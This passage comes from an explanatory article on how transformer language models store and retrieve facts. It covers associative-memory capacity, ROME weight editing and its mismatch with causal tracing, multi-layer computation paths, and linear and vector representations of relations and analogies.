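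The values were harder to interpret. Multiplying a value by the output embedding matrix shows which tokens it promotes. In the first ten layers, a value's top token almost never matched the word that came next in the passage that most activated the neuron. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the chance rate of 0.0004%, but most neurons still do not work like entries in a lookup table.

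A layer's prediction also usually comes from the summed values of many neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron. This is consistent with Google DeepMind's failure to find single neurons that store facts about athletes.

### A matrix as a memory

Meng and colleagues instead treat the second matrix of the MLP, $W_2$, as one memory. The key is now the whole pattern of neuron activations that a subject produces, and the value is the vector that the matrix returns for it. The simplest such memory, a linear associative memory, adds up one term for each fact:

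$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

When $W$ receives an input, each term returns its value $v_i$, scaled by the dot product of the input with $k_i$.

Suppose that $W$ stores two facts. The key $k_1$ stands for the Eiffel Tower and $k_2$ for the Colosseum, and the values $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the directions for Paris and Rome. All four vectors have length 1, and the two values are orthogonal. Looking up the Eiffel Tower gives

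$$W k_1 = (k_1 \cdot k_1)\, v_1 + (k_2 \cdot k_1)\, v_2$$

If the keys are orthogonal, $k_2 \cdot k_1 = 0$ and the result is exactly $v_1$. If the keys overlap by 0.2, the result is $v_1 + 0.2\,v_2$. Paris then scores 1 and Rome scores 0.2, so the memory still gives the right answer, with some interference from the other fact.

With only two facts, a better choice of weights removes the interference:

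$$W = \frac{v_1 (k_1 - 0.2\,k_2)^\top + v_2 (k_2 - 0.2\,k_1)^\top}{0.96}$$

Now $W k_1 = v_1$ and $W k_2 = v_2$, because each term gives zero when applied to the other fact's key. This correction works for any set of linearly independent keys, but such a set has at most $d$ keys in a $d$-dimensional space.

Interference becomes serious when many facts share an answer. Suppose the simple sum also stores the locations of monuments in Rome, and six of their keys each overlap with the Eiffel Tower's key by 0.2. Together they give Rome a score of 1.2, which is higher than Paris's score of 1.

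### How many facts fit

A $d \times d$ matrix has $d^2$ parameters, but it could hold only $d$ facts if the keys had to be orthogonal. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that when the keys and values are random directions, the simple sum stores about $d^2$ facts, up to logarithmic factors. This is possible because random directions in a large space are nearly orthogonal, and the right answer only has to score higher than every other answer. The result assumes that every fact has a different answer. If facts share answers, the capacity of a linear memory can fall to about $d$, for the reason that the monuments in Rome illustrate.

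Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for large random memories. With $n$ facts, the right answer has a score of about 1, while the score of a given wrong answer varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n}/d$. The highest of the $n-1$ wrong scores is therefore about

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{d}\,\sqrt{2 \log n}$$

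With $d = 1{,}000$ and 10,000 facts, this is about 0.43, so the right answer scores highest. With 100,000 facts it is about 1.5, and the right answer often doesn't score highest. Setting the expression equal to 1 gives $d^2 = 2n \log n$, or about 46,000 facts for this matrix. Barnfield and colleagues proved that no linear memory can reliably retrieve all the facts beyond this limit, and that suitably chosen weights can retrieve them up to the limit. The simple sum may need a larger matrix, since their proof that it works requires $d^2$ to be more than about $8n\log n$.

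Beyond the limit, the right answer can still rank near the top. That may be enough in a real model, where the right attribute usually does not rank first in the subject's own vector and later layers add more evidence.

A two-layer MLP with $m$ neurons can store about $md$ facts, again up to logarithmic factors. Nichani and colleagues also studied a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer that has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens. They showed two ways for it to store every answer:

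- Attention heads map the subject to all of its attributes and the relation to all of its possible answers. The right answer is in both sets, so it has the highest total.
- Attention heads add the subject's vector to the relation's vector, and the MLP maps each sum to the right answer.

The construction without an MLP closely resembles the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues observed in Pythia. The constructions with and without an MLP both need a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of facts. In experiments, small transformers reached nearly perfect accuracy with different splits of parameters between MLP and attention layers, as long as they had enough attention to pick out the relevant tokens. Capacity is therefore no reason to expect models to store facts only in MLP layers.

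These proofs assume that the embeddings are random and fixed, and that no answer belongs to two relations. Nichani and colleagues also proved that a simplified version of the model goes through a stage in which it uses only the relation. Asked for the capital of France, it would name the capital of a random country.

### Storing facts in the subject's vector

Training adjusts embeddings as well as the other weights, so a model could store facts in the embeddings themselves. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) show how in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. Their model has $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, and every subject has one answer for each relation. Each subject's embedding is a sum of codes for its $R$ answers, and the MLP picks out the one for the relation in the prompt.

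A selector of this kind can be simple. If $a$ is one binary digit of an answer's code and $r$ is 1 when the prompt asks for that relation and 0 otherwise, a neuron can compute

$$\max(0,\ a + r - 1)$$

This returns $a$ for the requested relation and 0 for the others. The neuron does not need information about which subject the prompt is about.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can recall all $NR$ facts with an embedding dimension of

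$$d = 6R \log N + 1$$

and an MLP whose width also grows only in proportion to $R \log N$. Going from a thousand subjects to a million roughly doubles the dimension. The total number of parameters is not much smaller than in an associative memory, because every subject still needs its own embedding. The facts have moved from the MLP to the embedding table.

Ravfogel and colleagues found that small transformers learned this kind of solution in training. To memorise random facts covering 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, a model needed at most 128 dimensions when its embeddings were trainable, and 512 when the subjects' embeddings were frozen at random values. In another experiment, they kept the MLP at 64 neurons and varied the number of subjects. The required dimension grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the embeddings were trainable, and roughly in proportion to it when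 they were frozen.

Researchers tested whether a transformer's MLP stored any particular facts. They froze a trained model, made up new random facts, and calculated subject embeddings that encoded the new answers. The frozen MLP retrieved a substantial share of the new facts, which it could do only if it had learned a general way to select answers.

When models with too few dimensions made mistakes, they often gave the correct answer to a different question about the same subject. With 48 dimensions and 16 relations, the model was right 59% of the time, and 84% of its errors were of this kind, compared with 0.37% expected if errors were random. In a model with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, the share was 39%.

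#### Questions with several steps

A question such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" combines two relations. Ravfogel and colleagues extended their construction to questions with $k$ steps and compared three ways to answer them. In the table, $O(\cdot)$ means the quantity grows at most in proportion to the expression in parentheses.

| Method | Layers | Embedding dimension | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|
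| Look up each step in the MLPs | $k$ | $O(k + \log N + \log R)$ | $O(NR)$ |
| Store the answers to all $k$-step questions in the subject's embedding | $k$ | $O(R^k \log N + k)$ | $O(R^k \log N)$ |
| Write out each intermediate answer | 1 | $O(R \log N + k)$ | $O(R \log N)$ |

With 10 relations and 3 steps, the second method has to fit 1,000 answers into each subject's embedding. Writing out the intermediate answers avoids this because the model can look up the embedding of each new person in turn. Ravfogel and colleagues also proved a lower bound showing that a model that answers in one pass needs a large capacity in either the embeddings or the other weights.

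#### From the toy model to language models

The theory assumes a single layer, one token for each subject and relation, and random facts in which no two subjects have the same answer for a given relation. Real facts follow patterns, and many names span several tokens that early layers must combine first.

The structure the theory predicts could still form in the middle layers. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to read attributes from the last token of the subject in five language models with 0.5 to about 14 billion parameters. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which counts a right answer as 1 if it ranks first and 0.5 if it ranks second. For facts about people, the score rose from 0.44 at the embeddings to 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually 50–80% of the way through the network.

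These results fit subject enrichment, but they do not show that language models use the geometric mechanism, since a probe can find information that the model does not use. Even if models use this mechanism, something must first put the attributes of Michael Jordan into the vector at "Jordan", and an associative memory in the early MLP layers could do that.

### Editing a fact with ROME

The argument that a fact sits in particular MLP layers has two premises. One is that restoring the outputs of those layers restores the answer, which Meng and colleagues showed with causal tracing. The other is that editing the layers' weights changes the answer. To test it, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which makes a model treat a false statement as a fact. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it takes three steps:

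1. Choose an MLP layer and record its neuron activations at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". Average them over about 50 short random texts that end with the name. The average is the key, $k_*$.
2. Search for an output vector, $v_*$, that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
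3. Change the layer's second matrix so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$.

The formula for the last step is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $W$ is the old matrix and $\hat{W}$ is the new one. The matrix $C = KK^\top$ describes how strongly each pair of key components tends to occur together, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. The added term is a single column times a single row, like one fact in the associative memory, so the change has rank one. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives $W k_* + (v_* - W k_*) = v_*$, as required.

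$C$ protects other facts. Without it, a subject whose key overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's by 0.2 would receive 20% of the change. If the two keys from the earlier example were the only ones, $C^{-1}$ would make the edit orthogonal to the Colosseum's key and leave that fact unchanged. A real layer stores far more keys, so the formula can only minimize the total squared error across them.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and questions about similar subjects. The table compares ROME with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on a test set of 7,500 statements.

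| GPT-2 XL | New answer beats old one | Also in paraphrases | Similar subjects keep their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as a colleague of the physician Joseph Lister, but still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy and astrophysics. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, with the best results on paraphrases at layer 18. Causal tracing had identified roughly the same places. The edits work in only one direction, so changing the Space Needle's location does not change the model's answer to a question about Seattle's most famous landmark.

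Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, and that the layers' outputs add up. They never claimed that each fact has its own layer.

### Where tracing and editing disagree

If a successful edit shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for 652 facts in GPT-J. Causal tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and similar methods usually edit. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with a rewrite score:

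$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises $p$ from 0.02 to 0.97, the score is 0.95 / 0.98, or about 0.97.

The tracing effect did not predict the score. Their correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

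This comparison is less informative because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and with other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when the edit had to produce the right answer from a subject corrupted with noise, which is also the input that causal tracing uses.

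These findings are compatible with Meng and colleagues' results because tracing and editing both pointed to the middle layers and the subject's last token when averaged over many facts, but tracing did not help choose which layer to edit for a particular fact.

The ROME formula suggests why an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. It does not require $W k_*$ to contain the old answer. If the layer stored nothing about the Eiffel Tower's city, the formula would still make it write $v_*$, and the search for $v_*$ has already ensured that the later layers turn this vector into "Rome". Hase and colleagues likewise suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others.

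Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a clearer case of the same reasoning failing, this time for truthfulness. They used probes to identify 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B that seemed to represent truthfulness. Optimised edits to these heads made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning the whole model. Edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well, and so did edits to 5 of 24 single heads chosen at random. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made, unless similar edits elsewhere fail.

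How closely tracing results match editing results also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the two across groups of layers in diffusion language models. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in layers with weak tracing effects. Both correlations are across groups of layers, so even the LLaDA result does not show that tracing can find the best layer for an individual fact.

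### How stable a traced location is

The premise about restoring activations has problems of its own. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a tool for tracing and editing facts, and reports that the traced layer for the Eiffel Tower changed with the wording of the prompt:

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
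| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

These are only a few examples. The first and last prompts both start with "The Eiffel Tower", so the model computes exactly the same vectors up to that point. The difference between layers 16 and 20 must therefore come from the noise used in tracing or from how the model uses those vectors at later tokens, not from looking up the tower in a different place.

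Restoring a component and removing it can also give different results. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* found that in the Qwen-based models it tested, restoring early attention outputs had a large effect, but keeping those outputs corrupted while restoring other activations made little difference. The paper attributes this mismatch to the second intervention not fully suppressing attention. A stronger intervention, which set the outputs of five layers at a time to zero, again indicated that early attention was important. Each model's results come from 100 facts.

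### Tracing the steps a fact needs

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process the subject, rather than for a single layer. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model, they used 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly with a single token.

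The prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" should continue with "German". The method first finds the layer by which the model has finished processing the name. It copies the name's vectors from one layer into all higher layers, which stops any further processing at those positions. The path ends at the earliest copied layer for which the model still answers "German". On average this was layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen, counting from zero, although a few facts needed layer 15 or even 20.

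The method then tests which of the earlier layers it can skip. It runs the same prompt with Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and saves the activations. It then feeds Merkel's embedding directly into a higher layer and fills the skipped layers with the activations for Gates. In the paper's illustration, the model still answers "German" after a jump to layer 4 but answers "English" after a jump to layer 5, so the longer jump skips something necessary. The search continues from layer 4, making the longest jump that works each time, until it reaches the end of the path.

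Hochman and colleagues call the result a minimal attribute-computation path. To look for an alternative, they repeated the search without requiring the path to end at the layer found in the first step. The table gives averages, and its path lengths count the embedding as one step.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of primary path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
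| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Last layer of alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

Nearly all the facts needed several layers. The paths often skipped layers in Qwen, but about two thirds of the primary paths in Llama did not. Alternative paths were longer and ended at much later layers.

The vector at the end of a path was necessary but often not sufficient. When Hochman and colleagues replaced it and everything above it with activations for the other subject, the model lost the right answer in more than 99% of cases on primary paths. When they kept only this final vector and replaced everything before it, Llama still failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. One reason is that later tokens also receive information from the subject's vector at intermediate steps. About half of the primary paths in Llama and 64% in Qwen had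 at least one layer that had to pass information to later tokens. For about 15% of all paths, this happened as early as the first layer, where the model should not yet have computed the attribute.

For about a third of the prompts in each model, the start of the primary path also worked when combined with the end of the alternative path. This makes it unlikely that each layer on one path has a fixed counterpart on the other.

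To check whether the activations for the wrong subject had distorted the paths, Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with the latest vector from the path instead. The primary paths hardly changed, with average lengths of 5.88 and 7.92. The alternative paths stayed about the same length but ended later, at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9 in Llama and 20.9 instead of 18.1 in Qwen. The number of steps is therefore more reliable than the depth at which the alternative paths end.

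The evidence for redundancy has an important limit, which the authors acknowledge: the alternative paths show what the deeper layers can do during an intervention. In an ordinary forward pass, the model may not use these layers to enrich the subject at all, and the authors suggest that they could be remnants of training. But the search tries only the longest jump at each step and looks for only two paths per fact, so it probably misses others that would also work.

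Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store each fact across several layers. Their results firmly support the weaker claim that several layers have to process the subject. A layer on the path might retrieve part of the fact, prepare the vector for a later lookup, or convert the result into a form that attention heads can use. One layer could still hold the decisive association while the others handle the remaining steps. The alternative paths do not rule this out, because a path can differ from the primary path and still share layers with it. The method also treats each layer as a unit, so it does not separate the contributions of attention and the MLP.

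Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit works when it changes a step that the computation has to pass through, whether or not the model stores the fact there. This could explain the mismatch between tracing and editing. They have not yet tested this directly, since their experiments replaced activations and did not edit weights.

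## Relations as maps from one entity to another

A model could answer every question about capitals by storing each country's capital separately. To represent the relation "capital of" itself, it needs a single operation that maps France to Paris, Poland to Warsaw, and other countries to their capitals. The linear classifier that Google DeepMind built for athletes' sports is an operation of this kind. The two simplest candidates are multiplying the subject's vector by a matrix and adding a fixed vector to it. Each works for some relations but fails for others, even though the model answers questions about those correctly too.

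### Approximating a relation with a matrix

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez et al., 2023) tested how well a matrix can replace the layers that turn a subject into an answer. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let $s$ be the residual stream at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and let $o$ be the vector at the final position after the last layer, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The computation between them can be written as $o = F(s, c)$, where $c$ is the rest of the prompt.

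This function runs through many layers and is not linear. Close to one particular subject $s_0$, however, calculus gives a linear approximation:

$$F(s,c) \approx F(s_0,c) + J(s-s_0) = Js + \bigl(F(s_0,c) - Js_0\bigr)$$

The Jacobian, $J$, is a matrix that contains the rate at which each coordinate of $o$ changes with each coordinate of $s$. The right-hand side is a matrix times $s$, plus a constant. Nothing guarantees that it also works for subjects far from $s_0$, such as other musicians. Hernandez and colleagues averaged the matrix and the constant over eight examples of the relation:

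$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \bigl(F(s_i,c_i) - J_i s_i\bigr), \qquad o \approx \beta W s + b$$

This map is called a linear relational embedding. If $F$ were exactly linear, every example would give the same $W$, and $\beta$ would be 1. In practice, $W$ understates how much the output changes between subjects, so it is multiplied by a constant $\beta$, which is 2.25 for GPT-J. $W$ and $b$ come from the model's own derivatives rather than from training on correct answers, so the map is less likely to contain knowledge the model lacks.

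Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J, using only subjects for which the model answered correctly. They measured faithfulness, defined as how often the map and the full model predict the same first token. Faithfulness averaged 59% and exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. The table gives four examples, with the results of a causal test.

| Relation | Faithfulness | Success in the causal test |
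|---|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative | 93% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 84% | 94% |
| Athlete to sport | 78% | 90% |
| Person to occupation | 41% | 55% |

Rewording the prompts for these relations changed the scores by at most five percentage points. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness, although GPT-J named the right person for dozens of companies. The relations on which linear methods fail most clearly tend to have people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that, because these sets of possible answers are so large, the model may need a more complicated computation over several layers.

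The map depends on subject enrichment, since it did much worse when applied to the subject's embedding. It also depends on the layer. For the relation between athletes and their sports, the map worked from layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. When the prompt was a bare list of names and sports, so that the answer came right after the name, faithfulness kept improving in later layers. This suggests that the later layers at the name's position replace information about the athlete with information about the next word.

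#### The causal test

A map could decode the answer from information that the model itself does not use. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. GPT-J gives "trumpet" for Miles Davis and "guitar" for Cat Stevens. If the map is right, the change to the Miles Davis vector that should produce "guitar" is

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o_{\text{guitar}} - o_{\text{trumpet}})$$

They added $\Delta s$ to the vector in the middle layer and ran the remaining layers as usual. An exact inverse of $W$ would magnify noise in the directions that barely affect its output, so they used an approximate inverse that keeps only the directions that affect it most.

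The edit made the new answer the model's top prediction 81% of the time on average, which is strong evidence that the directions in $W$ affect the answer. The figure is somewhat inflated because Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and number of directions that gave the best causal results for each relation. The edit also starts from the model's real output for Cat Stevens, so the map only has to give the right direction of change. Across relations, success in this test had a correlation of 0.84 with faithfulness.

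The maps can also reveal facts that the model does not output. When a prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J repeated "Oslo". In nearly 12,000 prompts of this kind, the model almost never gave the true answer, but the map applied to the last mention of the subject ranked it first 54% of the time.

*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) reports similar results using a different type of probe on two models. Linearity held in several cases and varied between layers, but rewording the question changed it only slightly.

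### How specific the maps are

A map that represents one relation should not work for others. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the map for each of 47 relations to the subjects of every other relation. Many maps worked for other relations, several with more than 70% accuracy. The maps from an occupation, a university degree and a character trait to the gender associated with each were partly interchangeable. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives start with the same token as the adjective.

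Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as which country a subject is connected with, whether the subject is a city or a dish. This would explain why they could replace 47 separate matrices, totaling 788 million parameters, with a shared structure of under a million parameters and get more answers right. But they trained the smaller structure on the right answers, and its advantage shrank on new subjects. In a larger set of 79 relations, it was right for 42% of new subjects, compared with 30% for always guessing a relation's most common answer.

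### Predicting which relations are linear

Training data may explain the differences between relations. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the subject and object of a fact appeared together in the training text, for 25 relations. In the OLMo models, a relation's average count had a correlation of 0.82 with its success in the causal test. Success was consistently above 90% once the average count reached about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. The stage of training at which a relation reached the threshold made little difference in the OLMo models. Some relations below these thresholds were also linear. The study did not change the training data to test whether frequency is the cause.

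Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, asked whether the subject's vector alone can predict how well a map will work. They computed Jacobians on neutral prompts such as "France is known for". To find what sets an entity $e$ apart from a few reference entities of the same type, they calculated

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i\,(s_e - s_i)$$

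and passed the result through the unembedding matrix. For each relation, they then checked how highly this readout, which they call an entity lens, ranked the model's answers. The lens uses no information about the relation.

In OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness ranged from 7.5% for a person's father to 87.5% for a country's capital. Across 28 relations, its rank correlation with the lens score was 0.74. Across seven models, this correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.74. Rohweder and colleagues argue that a relation is linear when the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector. The evidence is correlational, and the lens score is not always the best predictor of faithfulness. In Qwen3 8B, passing the subject's vector directly through the unembedding matrix gave a correlation of 0.79.

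Prominence also does not explain how well the maps work for relations with very few or very many possible answers. A map can give the correct gender for a person even when gender is not prominent, because there are only two answers to choose from. The maps did worse than the lens predicted for parents and chief executives, where almost every subject has a different answer.

Scoring only the first token can also overstate a map's accuracy. When prompted for where 91 people studied, OLMo produced "University" for 54 of them, so a map could score well by predicting that token, without identifying any particular university.

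Rohweder and colleagues also tested the components of the maps on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The complete map for capitals gave the right answer for 12 of them. It still gave 12 right answers when they replaced its subject term, $\beta W s$, with the one from the map for largest cities. The constant $b$ alone gave none. Putting the capital map's subject term into the largest-city map reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8. In this case, the constant does much to select the relation, while the matrix supplies information about the country that both relations can use. This fits Christ and colleagues' finding that the maps are not specific to one relation.

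### Adding a relation as a vector

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found an even simpler operation in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. They gave the model one example of a country and its capital, asked for the capital of Poland, and passed the vector at the final position through the unembedding matrix after each layer. "Poland" ranked first from layer 15 to layer 18, and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. The MLP output at layer 19 made the difference. Calling this output $r$, the result was roughly

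$$x_{\text{Poland}} + r \approx x_{\text{Warsaw}}, \qquad x_{\text{China}} + r \approx x_{\text{Beijing}}$$

The second equation is the stronger test, because $r$ comes from the prompt about Poland. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a meaningless repeating text, "table mug free China table mug free", after which it would normally predict "China". They then replaced the MLP outputs in the last layers with $r$. They ran the same kind of experiment for capitalising words and putting verbs into the past tense.

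The right answer became the top prediction for 21.3% of capitals, 53.5% of capitalised words and 7.8% of past tenses. The average rank of the right capital improved from about 10th to 3rd. The vector therefore usually raises the rank of the right answer, but often not to first place. In GPT-J, the same method worked well for capitalisation but only weakly for the other two tasks.

Adding a constant cannot work exactly when two subjects share an answer. If $r$ turned countries into their official languages, then

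$$x_{\text{Brazil}} + r = x_{\text{Portuguese}} = x_{\text{Portugal}} + r$$

and Brazil and Portugal would need the same vector. A matrix can avoid this by discarding the difference between the two countries. Consistent with this, Merullo and colleagues found no sign of the mechanism for languages or nationalities, although GPT-2 Medium answered more than 70% of those questions correctly. A one-to-one relation is not sufficient either, since results for plural nouns were mostly negative.

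The mechanism also seems to be specific to recall. When the prompt stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, "Warsaw" ranked first without "Poland" having ranked first earlier. In the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, removing 24 MLP layers cut accuracy on a task about colours to 1% when the model had to capitalise a word from the prompt. When it could copy the word unchanged, accuracy fell by only 17%.

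Merullo and colleagues added their vector after the country's name had already reached the final position. Hernandez and colleagues started from the subject's position in a middle layer, so their constant vector also had to account for moving the information to the final position. This difference may explain why they found that a constant vector without a matrix was a poor approximation.

Vector arithmetic can also be more accurate when it uses only the relevant part of each vector. The vector for "boat" encodes the word's spelling and grammar as well as its meaning. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) argues that arithmetic on meanings works only in a subspace that excludes the other information. For surface properties such as a word's first letter, using token induction heads to select the subspace gave much higher accuracy than using the full vectors.

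### Function vectors and concept vectors

If a model represents "opposite of" abstractly, the representation should be similar whether the prompt is in English, in French or in multiple-choice form. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, instead found that function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts.

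To find a more stable representation, Opiełka and colleagues compared each attention head's outputs on 1,050 prompts, covering seven relations in three formats. A head scored highly if its outputs were more alike for prompts with the same relation than for prompts with different relations, regardless of format. They summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to make a concept vector. In four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, at most one of the ten highest-scoring heads was also in the top ten for function vectors.

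Concept vectors varied less between formats, partly because of how the heads were chosen. Steering is a more independent test. Opiełka and colleagues mixed examples of antonyms and French translations in one prompt, ended it with "salty", and added an antonym vector. Without the vector, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation. The table shows which token gained the most probability and the size of the gain in percentage points.

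| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French examples | "su", the start of a French antonym (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice examples | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector encodes both the relation and the format, while the concept vector encodes mostly the relation. The concept vector can strengthen a relation that the prompt already demonstrates, but it apparently cannot introduce one, since it had almost no effect on prompts without examples. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept-vector heads may detect the relation while function-vector heads apply it, or that concept-vector heads are a backup circuit, but they did not test either idea.

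### Analogies

To complete the analogy "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", a model has to infer the relation "author of" from the first pair and apply it to *1984*. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song et al., 2025) studied 500 solved and 500 failed analogies for each of three models. It excluded analogies that the model could complete without the first pair. It also kept only those for which the model stated both facts correctly when asked directly, so ignorance of the facts does not explain the failures.

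Lee and colleagues inserted vectors from the analogy into a second prompt that asked the model to name the relation. When given vectors from "Jane Austen" and "*1984*", the model named the right relation much less often for failed analogies than for solved ones, although information about the entities themselves remained intact. Many failures therefore seem to involve a missing relation. The test is imperfect because the second prompt also names the other member of the pair, which may help the model infer the relation from that prompt.

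Lee and colleagues used two repairs on failed analogies, across three relations, to test whether applying the relation is a separate problem. They first replaced the opening pair of each failed analogy with one from a solved analogy. If the model still failed, they copied the vector for the second entity, such as Jane Austen, to the position of "as".

| Share of failed analogies | Gemma 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 2 13B |
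|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired by a new first pair | 38.4% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| Repaired by patching, out of the rest | 38.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| Repaired in total | 61.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

A token's vector depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the new first pair produced the same vectors as in the analogy the model had solved. Even so, more than 60% of the failed analogies still failed. The same encoded information was enough for one book or song but not for another, which supports the claim that models often encode a relation and then fail to apply it. The success of patching suggests that the information sometimes does not reach the later tokens in a usable form. However, the patching figures are for the best combination of layers, and neither repair worked for 38–50% of the failures.

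In story analogies, the model has to match whole situations. Lee and colleagues asked models which of two stories was analogous to a third, when the wrong option shared more nouns with the third. They counted pairs of tokens, one from each story, that were each other's closest match, such as "water" in a house and "air" in the lungs. The analogous story had more of these pairs than the misleading one when Qwen2.5 14B chose correctly, but the misleading story had more in most layers when it chose wrongly. The experiment did not test whether these matches cause the model's choices.

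#### How analogical mapping emerges

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on two groups of invented entities with the same pattern of relations. Each entity $e$ had a counterpart $e'$ in the other group, and a special token $f$ indicated that the model should output the counterpart. The model saw most of these pairs in training and had to infer the rest from the entities' relations.

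It first memorised the training facts, then learned to combine two relations, and only later found the missing counterparts. Before this last step, the embeddings of counterparts moved closer together, which Minegishi and colleagues measured with the Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \lVert h_e - h_{e'} \rVert^2$$

Attention from $f$ to the entity also increased. As accuracy rose, the difference between the vectors for $e'$ and $e$ became more parallel to the embedding of $f$. The model therefore seems to compute $e' \approx e + f$, the same kind of addition that Merullo and colleagues found for capitals.

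This ability did not develop when there were only 100 kinds of relation or when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was too strong. Wider models were not always better. The default task had only ten pairs of counterparts and held out a tenth of them, so each run tested very few new mappings.

Minegishi and colleagues gave Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters prompts describing two matching groups and measured the energy at each layer. The energy fell in the later layers as the probability of the right counterpart rose, much as it had fallen during training in the small model. This is weaker evidence for vector addition, because the energy measures how close counterparts are, while addition requires the difference between counterparts to be the same for every pair. Minegishi and colleagues also note that most of their evidence is correlational and that stronger causal tests,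 such as targeted activation patching, remain to be done.

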